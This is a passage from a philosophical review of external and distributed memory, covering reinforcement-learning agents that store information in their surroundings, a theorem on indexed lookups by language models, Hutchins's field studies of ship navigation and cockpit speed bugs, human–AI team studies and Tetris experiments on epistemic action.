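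All of this evidence would still not settle the whole dispute. Clark and Chalmers recommend using the word "belief" more widely than people ordinarily do because, they say, the wider use explains more. Even if evidence showed that this use leads to better predictions, it could not show that Otto had believed all along that the museum was on 53rd Street.

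## Proofs and simulations of memory kept in the environment

Proofs and simulations can show whether an external record can replace internal memory, and sometimes how much of it. A researcher can give a simulated agent with no internal memory a task that requires memory, and see whether it succeeds using an external record. A proof applies to every agent that meets its assumptions, but researchers still have to find out which real agents meet them.

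### One bit outside the agent

A reinforcement learning agent without memory chooses each action from its current observation alone. This works when the observation contains everything relevant to the choice. Satinder Singh and colleagues showed in 1994 that when the observation leaves out something relevant, an agent that remembers its whole history can do arbitrarily better.

Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling (1999), in *Learning Policies with External Memory*, let a memoryless agent store information in its environment, much as people tie a string around a finger or leave a book by the door to remind themselves of something. The agent's observations include a few external bits, which it can set and clear. In one task, a cart drives back and forth between an unloading point and a loading point along a line of five locations. It cannot sense whether it is loaded, and the locations in between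 look the same in both directions. One bit is enough to solve the problem. The cart sets the bit when it unloads and drives towards the loading point while the bit is set. When it loads, it clears the bit and drives back.

Most training runs found the shortest trip, but some later lost it. Peshkin and colleagues then added a second loading point that led to a punishment. An algorithm that penalized every action in a failed trip equally no longer found a good solution, but one that penalized unusual actions more heavily did.

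The bit is a representation in the full sense because it carries information about the load, the cart uses it for that reason, and flipping it would send the cart the wrong way. It is less clear whether the bit lies outside the agent, because Peshkin and colleagues describe the bits and the learner as two components of one agent.

In *The Act of Remembering* (2020), Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a memoryless agent with a large enough external store can do as well as any agent that remembers its whole history. But agents had trouble learning to use such a store on harder problems. In one task, an agent has to reach a cookie while an invisible force turns nine in ten of its upward moves into downward ones, unless it presses a button to switch the force off. One bit of external memory is enough to track whether the force is on, but neither of the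 learning methods they tried reliably solved the task with one bit.

Part of the trouble is that an agent with k bits has 2ᵏ possible contents to choose from at every step. The agent can also write things that are false. If it records that the force is off before it has touched the button, the learning algorithm raises its estimate of future reward although nothing in the world has changed, and learning becomes unstable. Toro Icarte and colleagues replaced the bits with a short list to which the agent could add only its current observation, so it could not record an event that had not happened. Agents with such lists usually needed less experience than agents with a standard recurrent network, and they solved some problems that the recurrent agents could not. An entry can still mislead if it goes out of date, for example when the agent stores the sight of the button and later presses it a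 second time.

Developers who train language models to keep notes now face a related problem. *Memory-R2* (2026) points out that an agent's stored notes become part of the environment it acts in later. If the agent writes different notes in two attempts at the same task, it then acts in different situations, so a training method that compares the attempts' scores will partly reward luck in the earlier notes.

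### Keeping time by moving

Deverett and colleagues gave their timing agents no internal memory. The agents had to reproduce time intervals of ten different lengths, from 167 to 1,667 milliseconds, and earned a reward if their wait was close enough to the interval.

The recurrent agent, with its internal counter, did this almost perfectly, and it also handled gaps that were shorter than, longer than or between those it had trained on. Neuroscientists have recorded activity much like the counter's in the parietal cortex of monkeys doing a similar task.

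The feedforward agent's route had two parts. The first began at the first flash, and the second began at the second flash and ended at the target. This agent learned more slowly, and its waits varied more. It waited too long after the shortest gaps and not long enough after the longest, and it did worse on gaps it had not trained on. Its waits also became more variable as the gaps grew longer, as they do in people and monkeys, and a statistical model of human timing roughly fitted its behaviour.

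Deverett and colleagues compare the strategy with that of rats, which in one experiment learned to time an interval by filling it with a fixed sequence of movements. *Ongoing behavior predicts perceptual report of interval duration* (2014) reports that when animals classified the same interval differently on different occasions, they had also behaved differently during it. This correlation fits the idea that animals use their movements as a clock, but an animal with a fast internal clock might also move differently. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter would have to disturb the movements and see whether the judgement changes.

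The feedforward agent responds to each view in a fixed way, so if it returns to an earlier view, it repeats the actions that followed and gets stuck in a loop. The number of views it can tell apart therefore limits how long an interval it can time.

*Chronocooked* (Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated kitchen where an agent puts an onion in an oven and collects the soup after a delay that nothing on the screen reveals. Recurrent agents with enough memory succeeded, but an agent without recurrence showed only limited ability. The size of the kitchen may help to explain this less favourable result, since a grid of at most five squares by three leaves little room for a timed walk. An agent could also collect the soup without any sense of time by trying the oven at every step, so Pednekar and colleagues recorded when each agent began checking.

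Whether the feedforward agent learned its strategy depended on the training protocol. When Deverett and colleagues computed the reinforcement signal from stretches of 10 frames instead of 100, so that most gaps were longer than a stretch, the feedforward agent did much worse but the recurrent agent was unaffected. An eye movement at the start of a gap brings a reward only at the end, and the feedforward agent needed a training signal that covered both.

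### Artifacts and the reduction theorem

Martin and colleagues set out to define in general when an environment works as memory. They call an observation an artifact if it guarantees that the agent made a particular other observation earlier.

Their example is a reader, Alice, who marks her place in a book by folding the corner of the page. Let A stand for seeing a folded page, B for seeing an unfolded one, and C for seeing something unrelated. Alice sees A only if she has already seen B, so A is an artifact of B. Suppose that her last five observations were

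C, B, C, C, A.

She can delete the B, leaving C, _, C, C, A, and anyone who knows her habit can fill the gap. The Artifact Reduction Theorem states this in general. Let h be a history that contains an artifact and the earlier observation it guarantees, let h′ be the same history without that earlier observation, and let N be whatever the agent observes next. Then

I(N; h) = I(N; h′),

where I(X; Y) is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. The shorter history predicts the next observation as well as the full one does.

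The proof takes one step. For Alice, the chain rule for mutual information gives

I(N; h) = I(N; h′) + I(N; B | h′).

The last term is the information the deleted B would add to h′. It is zero because h′ contains the folded page, which guarantees B. If a history contains several artifacts that guarantee different observations, the agent can delete one observation for each.

The theorem is about the number of entries in a record, and a record with fewer entries does not always take fewer bits. The folded page made B certain, so an ideally compressed record would already use no space for B. Finding a reduction in bits requires comparing Alice's world with one in which the fold is less informative.

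Martin and colleagues prove that a suitable world, which they call an artifactless copy, always exists. It has the same observations, actions and rewards, but adds noise so that no observation guarantees an earlier one. The amount of noise can be arbitrarily small. If one folded page in a hundred in the copy got its fold in some other way, the fold would no longer be an artifact, but Alice would need only about 0.08 bits per fold, on average, to record whether hers was an exception. Two worlds can therefore require almost the same amount of memory even though only one contains an artifact.

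Because the definition requires certainty, an artifact, unlike a representation, can never be wrong in its own environment. A real folded corner can be wrong if somebody else folded it. The definition also covers regularities that nobody would call memory. For example, thunder would be an artifact of lightning for an observer who never missed a flash. Martin and colleagues accept that many external records give only partial information, and they leave those to future work.

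### Measuring what the environment saves

Their definition of externalized memory concerns an agent's capacity, measured by its number of learnable parameters. Martin and colleagues tightened the definition in slides from May 2026. An agent now externalizes memory if it does at least as well with artifacts as some larger agent of the same design does in the copy without artifacts, and no agent of its own size or smaller does as well in that copy. The difference in size between the agent and the larger one is an upper limit on how much memory the environment has supplied.

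In the experiments, an agent searched a 13-by-13 grid for a goal it could not see. Each cell had its own faint pattern of black pixels. Reaching the goal earned one point and sent the agent back to the start. The simplest agents used linear Q-learning, which rates each of the four possible moves by a weighted sum of the pixels in view. Martin and colleagues gave them between 16 and 576 weights per move, and trained 30 agents of each size in each version of the grid. One version showed only the faint patterns, and another had a line on the floor marking the shortest path to the goal. Other versions had a path eight steps longer than necessary, a path that veered away from the goal, a random walk, or geometric shapes that served as landmarks. In the last version, the agent left a fading trail. The table gives the average number of points.

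| Visible in the grid | 16 weights | 64 weights | 256 weights | 400 weights | 576 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Slightly longer path | 553 | 2,655 | 8,896 | 8,874 | 9,258 |
| Misleading path | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
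| Landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
| Agent's own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

Agents with 16 weights per move that could see the shortest path scored more than three times as much as agents with 64 weights and no path. Martin and colleagues conclude that the path replaced at most 48 weights per move. But the 16-weight agents also scored about the same as agents with 400 weights and no path, which by the same reasoning would put the limit at 384. The estimate depends heavily on which larger agent is used for comparison.

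The experiments test the definition of externalized memory and show that a mark on the floor can make a much smaller agent competent. The agent is smaller because it has fewer learned weights, which store habits built up over thousands of trips. The experiments do not test the reduction theorem, which is about records of recent observations, because these agents keep no such records.

The number of weights also determined how much a linear agent could see. An agent with 16 weights saw a patch of 4 by 4 pixels around itself, while an agent with 576 weights saw all of its own cell and the eight cells around it. Since only a tenth of the pixels are black, nearly one small patch in five is completely blank, so many locations look the same to a 16-weight agent without a path. The path therefore makes up for a small field of view as well as for missing memory.

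Martin and colleagues also trained small neural networks called DQNs, which always saw the full image, and these gained less from the path. A three-layer DQN with 16 units per layer scored 4,313 with the path, against 4,179 for one with 32 units and no path, a gap of about one standard error. Without a path, three-layer networks also scored lower than two-layer networks of the same width. Since larger DQNs did not always score higher, a smaller one matching a larger one is weak evidence that the path served as outside memory.

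The most surprising result is that, with 576 weights, agents that saw the misleading path scored as well as agents that saw the shortest path. Martin and colleagues infer that agents do not just follow whatever line they see, because following this one would have taken them past the goal. Even the random path and the landmarks helped agents with at least 64 weights. Presumably any distinctive mark helps an agent recognise where it is, and the agent learns through training what to do there. A path that misleads a person does not misrepresent anything to an agent that has learned where to leave it.

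The agent's own trail gave the weakest result. Pixels darkened where the agent walked and later faded at random, and the agent received no reward for leaving a mark. The trail passed the statistical test at only one capacity, 256 weights, where agents with a trail outscored agents with 400 weights and no trail. However, 256-weight agents without a trail also outscored those 400-weight agents (6,842 against 6,434). At 256 weights, agents with a trail outscored those without one by about 1.4 standard errors, which could be chance. Agents with trails had higher averages at all five capacities, so there may be a small effect. In their slides, Martin and colleagues say the definition is "approximately satisfied in a few cases" here.

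### Whether a drawn path is memory

The experimenters drew the shortest path before the agent took a step, and it shows the way to a goal the agent has never visited. Martin and colleagues nevertheless defend calling it external memory. They use the philosopher Kourken Michaelian's criteria, which Matthew Sims and Julian Kiverstein had already applied to the trails of slime moulds. Under these criteria, a memory should help with decisions, be open to change, and have some process that selects what is relevant. The agent cannot change a drawn path, so the path fails the second criterion. Martin and colleagues reply that the path still reduces the capacity an agent needs, and suggest that reading may be more basic than writing and that the criteria may need refining.

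The line on the floor is better described as information that the experimenters supplied. A visitor who follows signs to a museum needs to remember less than one who navigates without them, but the signs record what the people who put them up knew and are not the visitor's memory. The line guides the agent's behaviour and could point the wrong way, so it may well be a representation outside the agent, but it does not record anything the agent did.

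The slides' argument for external memory assumes that reaching a goal takes a fixed amount of capacity, so if an agent manages with less, the rest must have come from the environment. But drawing a path makes the task easier. An agent without a path has to learn the right direction for up to 169 separate locations, while an agent with one can tell from a few pixels whether the path runs across or up and down, and can learn a rule that works almost everywhere along it. The easier task needs less capacity, so there is no missing portion for the environment to hold.

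By the original definition, even the control grid without a path is not strictly free of artifacts. Every trip begins in the same cell, so an agent that sees a view different from the starting one must have seen the starting view earlier. The May 2026 version adds a condition on what happens between the two observations, which may exclude such cases.

Martin and colleagues suggest that the drawn path could have come from another agent, which seems the most promising way to interpret the experiment. If one agent wore a path into the floor and another followed it, the path would record the first agent's past and guide the second. The memory would then belong to the pair or the population, and the agent following the path would have learned only how to read it.

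The agent's own trail is the best candidate for the agent's memory, because the agent made it and later used it, but it produced the least evidence. The strongest evidence came from the drawn path, which is a much weaker candidate. The timing experiment of Deverett and colleagues is a more convincing case of an agent's memory, because the agent moved its own gaze, and the gaze's position recorded something that had happened to the agent. Martin and colleagues write that there was no evidence of reinforcement learning agents using their surroundings as memory before their own experiments, but the timing experiment had provided such evidence seven years earlier.

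### The cost of reading a store

An outside record is useful only if the agent can find the right part of it. In *The Library Theorem*, Mainen (2026) calculates how much work that search takes for a language model that keeps notes outside its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once.

Mainen treats the store as N pages, each small enough to fit in the window, and lets the model read one page per step. The model has no information about a page before reading it. If the pages are in no useful order, it must read (N + 1)/2 of them on average to find an item, and all N in the worst case. With an index, it needs at most ⌈log_b N⌉ + 1 page reads, where b is the number of branches listed on each index page and the brackets mean rounding up. Mainen assumes that someone has already built the index and keeps it correct, and that the items have a definite order, as words in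 a dictionary do.

Finding one item among 1,000 pages takes about 500 page reads on average without an index, and at most 4 with an index that has 10 branches per page. The difference adds up over a long task. If a model starts with an empty store, adds one page at every step and looks up one item each time, then after 1,000 steps it will have read about 250,000 pages without an index and at most 4,000 with one.

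Mainen applies the mathematics of the B-tree, a data structure that Bayer and McCreight described in 1972, to the context window and tests whether models behave as the theory predicts. He asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to find the value paired with a given number in a store with ten items per page. The values were random strings, so the model could not have learned them in training. With 500 items, it read a median of 21 pages without an index and 1 page with one.

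That count leaves out the index itself, which the model also has to read and which grows with the store. So even with an index, the total text the model processed rose from 842 tokens (words or pieces of words) for 50 items to 5,950 for 2,000. But searching 2,000 items without an index took about 914,000 tokens.

Mainen also tested models without an index on pages they were told were sorted. A model can then use binary search, in which it opens the middle page, checks whether the item comes before or after it, and repeats this on the remaining half. GPT-4o-mini lost track of where it was in the search and needed 21 reads for 500 items. GPT-5.4, a much more capable model, needed 5, about the fewest that binary search allows, though it needed fewer still with an index. The number of reads an index saves therefore depends on how well the model can search without it, as one would expect if external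 resources complement internal ones.

In another test, Mainen shuffled the index so that each entry pointed to the wrong page. With 500 items, accuracy fell from 94 per cent to 58 per cent. The model had also achieved 94 per cent with no index. With the shuffled index, it went to the page listed, did not find the item, and fell back on searching page by page. This is good evidence that the index is a representation and not only a support, because its content determined which page the model opened and wrong content led to predictable mistakes.

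### A store that the model ignored

The index stopped helping when the entries covered facts the model seemed to have learned in training. Mainen replaced the random strings with one-sentence encyclopedia entries on subjects such as acetylene, and gave GPT-4o-mini a two-level index, in which a main list pointed to sections and each section listed its pages. Accuracy was 90 per cent for stores of up to 100 entries, then fell to 27 per cent for 200 entries and 43 per cent for 500. In most of the 30 trials with 200 entries, the model opened no pages of data. It used up its 100,000-token allowance in 22 of the 30.

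Mainen argues that the model recognised the subject and answered from its weights before it had finished the lookup. He attributes the failure to familiar content alone, because the same two-level index worked well with random strings and numbers. But his results suggest that the failure came from combining familiar content with a longer chain of lookups. With a one-level index and the same encyclopedia entries, the model was right every time for 200 entries and 90 per cent of the time for 500. Mainen reports GPT-5.4's results only for random strings, where it made no mistakes, so the failure may be specific to a weak model.

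He recommends that language models build indexes, which requires understanding the material, and that ordinary software look things up in them. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) differ on the model's own knowledge, arguing in *Position* that an agent should use an outside tool only if it cannot complete the task reliably by internal reasoning. By this standard, a model that already knows about acetylene may skip the encyclopedia.

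The disagreement depends on which source is the authority. In Mainen's test, the correct answer was whatever the page said, and a true statement about acetylene in other words did not count. The same applies to someone's current address or the latest version of a shared plan, where the model's weights may hold an older answer that still seems right. It hardly matters whether the model looks up a settled fact of chemistry. Reliable internal knowledge is therefore a good reason to skip an external store only when the facts have not changed since training.

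### Agents that had a choice

Most of the agents that kept information in their surroundings had nowhere else to keep it. The feedforward timing agent, the cart and the grid agents had no internal record of recent events, by design. This is a sensible way to test whether external memory can work, but it doesn't show how often an agent with a working internal memory would use external memory.

The few agents that had both kinds of memory available tended to use the internal one. The recurrent timing agent could have swept its gaze across the screen, but it kept its gaze almost still and counted inside the network. GPT-4o-mini often answered from its weights when the entries were familiar and the lookup was long. These cases don't establish a rule. In the timing task, an outside record was no easier to use or more accurate than an internal counter, whereas a shopping list saves a person a good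 deal of memorising. How often real agents rely on their surroundings depends on such differences in effort and accuracy, which researchers can measure only where the agents normally work.

Mainen reads the Library Theorem as support for extended cognition, and describes a language model with an indexed file system as a different cognitive system rather than a model with a tool. But the proof only counts page reads and would hold equally for a clerk with a card catalogue, so Rupert, who thinks that cognition stays inside the organism, could accept its results. Mainen adds that the coupling is genuine only if the model treats the file system as authoritative, which is close to the condition that Otto automatically endorse what he reads in his notebook. That condition is a philosophical premise that the theorem does not imply. Someone who already accepts it can use the theorem to calculate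 how much a well-organised notebook adds to the mind it belongs to.

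## Field studies of crews, instruments and shared work

Simulated agents store information in their surroundings when their design gives them no better option. People at work can rely on their own memories, instruments, paperwork or colleagues, and field researchers can observe which of these they use. Hutchins developed his approach, distributed cognition, from such observations on navy ships and in airliner cockpits.

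### Following information through a crew

Hutchins was a civilian scientist at a US Navy laboratory when he began studying navigation teams in 1984. He planned to study how individual sailors think in their normal surroundings, and realised only after his first period at sea that the thinking was spread across the team. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he complains that anthropologists interested in thought had borrowed psychology's indoor methods and lost track of how people use what they know. He wanted recordings of people doing their jobs. Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, describe taking notes aboard several ships, recording audio on two of them and audio and video on another.

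The researcher follows information from one medium to the next, for example from a sight to a spoken number, a written entry and a line on a chart. At each transfer, the researcher asks what form the information has and what someone must do to pass it on, and only then asks what must happen in anyone's head. Hutchins thinks working in this order gives a better account of the mental work than a list of official procedures, because it shows which parts of the job the instruments and colleagues have already done.

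### Fixing a ship's position

Most of the time, one sailor keeps track of a navy ship's position. Near land, the work comes too fast for one person, and a team takes over. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, summarise the routine on the ship Hutchins calls the Palau, a helicopter transport entering San Diego harbour. Up to ten people fix the ship's position, usually every three minutes.

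*Friends at last?* (Toon 2014) describes how a ship's navigation team takes a bearing. In the pilothouse, a plotter and a recorder choose landmarks and pass the names to two bearing takers, one on each side of the ship. A bearing taker finds the landmark through an alidade, a sight with a compass scale in view, and reads off its direction, say 237 degrees. The bearing taker reports the number by telephone, and the recorder writes it in a log and repeats it aloud. The plotter sets the arm of a special protractor to 237 and draws a line through the landmark on the chart, and the ship must be somewhere on that line.

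Two such lines are enough to give a position, but the team always takes three. Since no reading is perfect, the lines form a small triangle, and a bad bearing normally makes it bigger. An error of two degrees on a landmark three nautical miles away moves a line by about 190 metres, which is easy to see on a harbour chart. The team can therefore notice when a bearing in the log is wrong, which makes the bearing a representation in the full sense.

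The people at each step know different things. The bearing taker may see 237 as just three digits on a scale, and the job does not require thinking of it as a direction. Seifert and Hutchins found that bearing takers therefore often miss mistakes they could have recognised. The plotter has to treat the number as a direction but cannot see the landmark through the sight. The navigator has an overview of the process, mostly from reading charts and logs. Nobody is aware of everything that happens during a cycle.

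Seifert and Hutchins were surprised by how many errors the teams made, since the teams caught virtually all of them before they left the team. The teams caught them partly because of the order in which sailors learn the jobs. Novices start by gathering readings and move on to processing them, so they advance along the same path as the data. A plotter who sees a strange bearing has usually taken bearings and knows how they go wrong. Seifert and Hutchins don't think anyone designed the career path for this purpose.

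The crew's social arrangement performs some functions that a programmer would build into software. On the Palau, a chief tells a sailor to watch the depth gauge and report when the water is less than 20 fathoms deep. Hutchins compares the sailor to a daemon, a program that waits for a condition and then sends a signal. The log similarly lets the plotter work at a different pace from the bearing takers.

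### A cockpit's memory for speeds

An airliner's wings cannot hold it up at low speed unless the crew extends slats and flaps, which enlarge them. If the crew extends the slats and flaps too late, the plane comes close to stalling, and if too early, the fast air strains them. The pilots therefore need to know several speeds accurately, and these depend on the plane's weight that day. Hutchins's cockpit study describes how crews of one jet, the MD-80, handle these speeds, drawing on manuals, simulator recordings and more than 100 flights he observed.

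About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when there is little else to do, the pilot who is not flying reads the plane's weight from a display and opens a booklet of speed cards at the matching page. The cards go up in steps of 2,000 pounds, so for a weight of 121,600 pounds the pilot picks the card for 122,000. The first six speeds on the card are the slowest at which the plane can safely manoeuvre with the wings in each position, and the last two are for landing.

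| Wing position | Speed on the card (knots) | Marker on the dial |
|---|---|---|
| Slats and flaps in | 227 | Yes |
| Slats out, flaps in | 177 | Yes |
| Flaps at 11° | 155 | No |
| Flaps at 15° | 152 | Yes |
| Flaps at 28° | 142 | No |
| Flaps at 40° | 137 | No |
| Landing, flaps at 28° | 132 | No |
| Landing, flaps at 40° | 128 | Yes |

One pilot props the card where both pilots can see it and reads the speeds aloud. Each pilot then slides four small markers, called speed bugs, to 227, 177, 152 and 128 on the rim of their own airspeed dial. Ten to fifteen minutes later, the plane begins to slow and the needle moves towards the first marker. As it gets close, the pilot flying calls for the next wing position and the other pilot moves the handle.

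With the markers, the pilot only has to see that the needle is near a mark, rather than remember 227, read the needle and compare the two numbers. The pilots still need to know what each marker means, because nothing on the dial names the wing positions. So the information that guides the crew is partly on the dial, partly in the other pilot's speech and partly in what both pilots learned in training.

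A fifth marker, orange and known as the salmon bug, shows the target speed for the final approach. The pilot not flying must speak up whenever the plane strays more than five knots from it. At 500 feet this pilot also makes a routine call such as "Five hundred feet, plus four, seven down", which means four knots too fast and descending at 700 feet per minute. The pilot could subtract to find the difference, but the base of the salmon bug is about ten knots wide, so the speed is within the limit if the needle points to any part of it. An engineer who wrote the specifications for the dial in another airliner told Hutchins that the specifications did not set the width of the base, so the designers had not planned this use.

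The speeds end up on the card, on two dials, in what the pilots say and probably in what they remember. The pilots check their dials against each other and against the card, so they can catch a slip in setting one marker. These checks don't help if the pilot opened the booklet at the wrong page, because then all the copies are wrong in the same way. To catch that mistake, someone has to compare the weight printed on the card with the weight on the display a few inches above it.

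### Cognitive artifacts

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman calls devices like these cognitive artifacts, meaning things people make to hold, display or process information. Hutchins disagrees with Norman's description of speed bugs as memory aids, because the bugs don't improve the pilots' memories. They let the crew replace remembering with a judgement about whether two things are close together, and in his view the cockpit remembers the speeds. He makes the same point about the navigator's tools, none of which amplifies an ability the sailor already had. The protractor, for example, turns a problem about angles into lining up an edge.

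Like Hutchins, Norman held that an artifact changes the task a person faces, and that only an observer looking at person and artifact together would see an improved ability. They disagree mainly about whether that combined ability should be called memory. Hutchins thinks it should, because the crew creates a record inside the cockpit, saves it and later uses it to organise its actions.

### Whether a crew is a cognitive system

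Hutchins attributes the cognitive properties that a crew has, but its members lack, to how the group is organised. Reliability is a better example of such a property than the ability to fix a ship's position, since a single sailor usually does that. The number of errors that go unnoticed depends on who can overhear whom and who has done whose job before, so it cannot be worked out from individual error rates alone. If a navy trained each sailor for only one post, crews would probably make about as many mistakes as before but notice fewer of them.

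Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, argues that none of this requires a group that thinks. When people say a team solved a problem, they mean only that several agents brought about the result together. This holds whether or not one of them could have done it alone. By contrast, a review in Metapsychology reports that the philosopher Bryce Huebner counts the navigation team and its tools as a genuine cognitive system.

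Hutchins deliberately defines cognition broadly, as computation that passes representations from one medium to another, so that the same terms apply inside and outside the head. His case does not rest on a group mind, and he insists that describing the team in these terms is "not a metaphorical extension at all". But by this definition, a family with a shopping list on the fridge also counts as remembering that it is out of milk. Whether the crew counts as cognitive therefore follows from the definition, and observing ships cannot confirm or refute it.

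His claim about explanation is stronger. A complete theory of pilots' memories would explain why the cockpit needs cards and markers, but not how the crew extends the flaps at the right speed. Ludwig could agree with that, and so could a defender of embedded cognition, who would describe the crew as individuals well supported by tools and by one another. I think the evidence from both studies favours treating the crew and its instruments as the unit when explaining how well the job is done, but it doesn't settle whether that unit thinks.

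Toon points out another limit, which is that explaining how representations move around a ship assumes they already mean something. The digits 237 have a meaning because navigators share conventions about compasses, and the study of a single voyage does not explain where those conventions came from. For a similar reason, Bruno Latour, a sociologist of science who reviewed the book alongside Keller and Bazerman, complains that Hutchins stops too early. Some of the landmarks that the bearing takers sight are there because the mapmakers wanted them there, so one can ask why the system includes the team's instruments but not the mapmakers.

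### What observation leaves untested

Watching people work is the best way to find out where information travels. An experimenter would probably not think to test the width of the salmon bug before seeing a pilot use it. But an observer doesn't change anything, so a field study cannot show which links the work needs. Hutchins says that he cannot know how well or for how long the pilots remember the speeds, and perhaps most of them could land safely from memory without the speed markers. He also never saw a crew fail to set the speeds, so he has no failures to compare with the successes.

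Hutchins calls his account of the cockpit "somewhat stylized", and regulations or airline policy require most of what it describes. It is therefore better evidence of how the procedure is meant to work than of how crews vary.

Some variation arises without an experimenter. On the Palau, a major mechanical failure forced the navigation team to find a new way of organising its work, and the improvised procedure soon became regular. Like retraining an agent after removing one of its resources, this shows that the team could adapt, not that the lost equipment had been unimportant. Micronesian navigators sail between islands without charts, treating the canoe as still while the water and a reference island move past it. Hutchins argues that they solve the same problem as the Palau's crew, by combining several partial clues to position. Navigation therefore does not require a chart, though the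 Palau's crew might well be unable to navigate safely without one.

Going beyond field observation requires deliberately changing something. Hutchins used a computer simulation to explore how communication affects groups, and found that more communication was not always better. According to UCSD, his university, he and his colleagues also put a new cockpit display in a NASA simulator and compared it with the one in the Boeing 747-400. Researchers could also use a simulator for a sharper test, moving a pilot's speed marker by ten knots and checking whether the flaps come out ten knots early or late.

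### Teams that work with AI agents

Researchers are now using similar methods to study teams that include AI. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, studied four members of a science team from March to June 2026 using interviews, five observed working sessions and some of their chats with an AI system. The team kept slides, notes, data definitions and specifications in a shared store that both people and AI agents could read.

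The store saved a lot of explaining, but it didn't keep the team in agreement. Agents did not reliably bring up earlier material when it mattered. In some sessions an agent asked the team structured questions, one at a time, and three people gave three different answers to one of them. The team settled such differences by talking, and much of what they said was never recorded in the store. So when one specialist handed agent-written code to another, the recipient could see what it did but often not why.

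Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, report a related problem at a large technology company, where more than 20 teams used an AI agent that could read their files and join their chats. The agent treated every file as equally current and cited old or speculative notes as if they were settled. It also tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs, apparently lacking knowledge of who on the team dealt with what, which psychologists call transactive memory. The evidence comes from interviews with 17 people, so it covers what users noticed and remembered and may miss subtler errors.

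The cockpit's speed card avoids the trouble with old files because the weight is printed on it, so a pilot can check at a glance whether it still applies. Most shared documents have nothing comparable. The navy plotter also has an advantage over the AI agent from having once done the bearing taker's job, while the agent has only what the team wrote down. Recording the reasons for decisions and marking which files are out of date would probably help. Lindley and colleagues recommend similar changes but call their cases illustrative, and neither study compared work with and without such records.

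## Laboratory experiments on people who share or offload knowledge

Hutchins could watch a crew pass information around a cockpit, but he couldn't tell which steps the crew needed. An experimenter can randomly assign some people to work with a familiar partner or a saved file and others to work without one, then compare how they perform. Random assignment makes it possible to tell what caused a difference. However, the tasks are usually short, and many participants are students who are new to the tool or partner.

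### Rotating pieces in Tetris

The rotating shapes in Clark and Chalmers's argument come from research on Tetris players. In Tetris, pieces made of four squares fall one at a time, and the player moves and turns them to fill rows at the bottom of the screen. In *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, Kirsh and Maglio (1994) recorded the timing of every keystroke and compared the players with RoboTetris, a program that identifies a piece, chooses a place for it, and only then plans the moves.

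A player who worked like RoboTetris would never turn a piece more than necessary. An L-shaped piece has four orientations and turns in only one direction, so it should need zero, one, two or three quarter turns equally often, or 1.5 on average. The players turned their pieces more than this. They often started turning a piece 400 to 600 milliseconds after it appeared, and occasionally within the first 100 milliseconds, when part of it was still hidden.

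Kirsh and Maglio think it unlikely that the players were acting on a first guess and then changing their minds, because undoing a wrong turn takes between 75 and 750 milliseconds and good players should have learned to wait. They conclude that many of the turns were epistemic actions, meaning physical actions whose main purpose is to make thinking easier, faster or more reliable. Pragmatic actions, by contrast, bring a player closer to a goal on the board.

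Players' early turns support this conclusion better than the number of extra turns does. At medium speed, a piece takes about half a second to come fully into view, and turning it early reveals the whole shape 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. Some pieces look alike at first but enter in different columns. Players turned a piece early most often when neither its visible part nor its column identified it, although none reported noticing the columns.

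The other habit was to move the piece to the side wall and back before dropping it, apparently to count the columns. Players did this in about 1 per cent of drops. Experts dropped pieces from an average of about 16 squares up, but from about 20 squares after going to the wall. Judging the column is harder from higher up, so a check would be most useful then. If players had simply changed their minds, the detour would have taken time and they would have dropped the piece from lower than usual.

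Kirsh and Maglio's best-known result is their estimate that turning a Tetris piece on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including 200 to choose the button, while turning it mentally takes 800 to 1,200. Clark and Chalmers quote the mental figure as about 1,000. Kirsh and Maglio's mental estimate comes from a pilot test in which three players saw two pieces at different angles and pressed a button to say whether they matched or were mirror images.

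The figure for mental rotation appears to be the whole response time, including the time to look at both pieces and press the button. The average times that Kirsh and Maglio plot lie between 0.6 and 1.3 seconds and rise steadily as the angle grows from 0 to 180 degrees, so an extra 90 degrees can have added at most about 350 milliseconds. A mental turn may therefore be nearly as quick as a physical one. Players would still have a reason to turn pieces on the screen, because holding a mental image takes attention and memory.

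### Whether the extra turns pay off

Maglio, Wenger and Copeland (2003), in *The Benefits of Epistemic Action Outweigh the Costs*, tested the idea under tighter control. Fifteen students watched a rapid series of falling pieces and then judged whether a final piece would fit a board. In some trials, the series included a preview of the final piece, the board or both. Answers took 528 milliseconds on average with a preview and 673 without. The experimenters decided when a preview appeared, so the preview must have caused the difference.

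Maglio and colleagues also measured mental capacity as the chance that someone who had not yet answered would do so in the next instant. They estimated that a preview raised this chance by about 38 per cent. This gain was larger than the percentage of a 4.4-second trial taken up by two extra keypresses, one to turn the piece too far and one to correct it.

These are percentages of different things. In absolute terms, the preview saved 145 milliseconds, but two keypresses take about 150 milliseconds at the fastest rate Kirsh and Maglio recorded and 500 at the average rate. Extra turns would therefore save time only if players made them while they had to wait anyway, for example while the piece was still falling.

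The best players also seem to make few epistemic actions. Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, collected 173 games from 59 players, mostly at two tournaments. They counted possible epistemic actions by five criteria, some of which were broad enough to include slips and changes of plan. By the broader criteria, the actions became more common as players improved from a low level and then almost disappeared among experts. In a game of more than a million points, one player turned a piece further than necessary once in 1,281 pieces.

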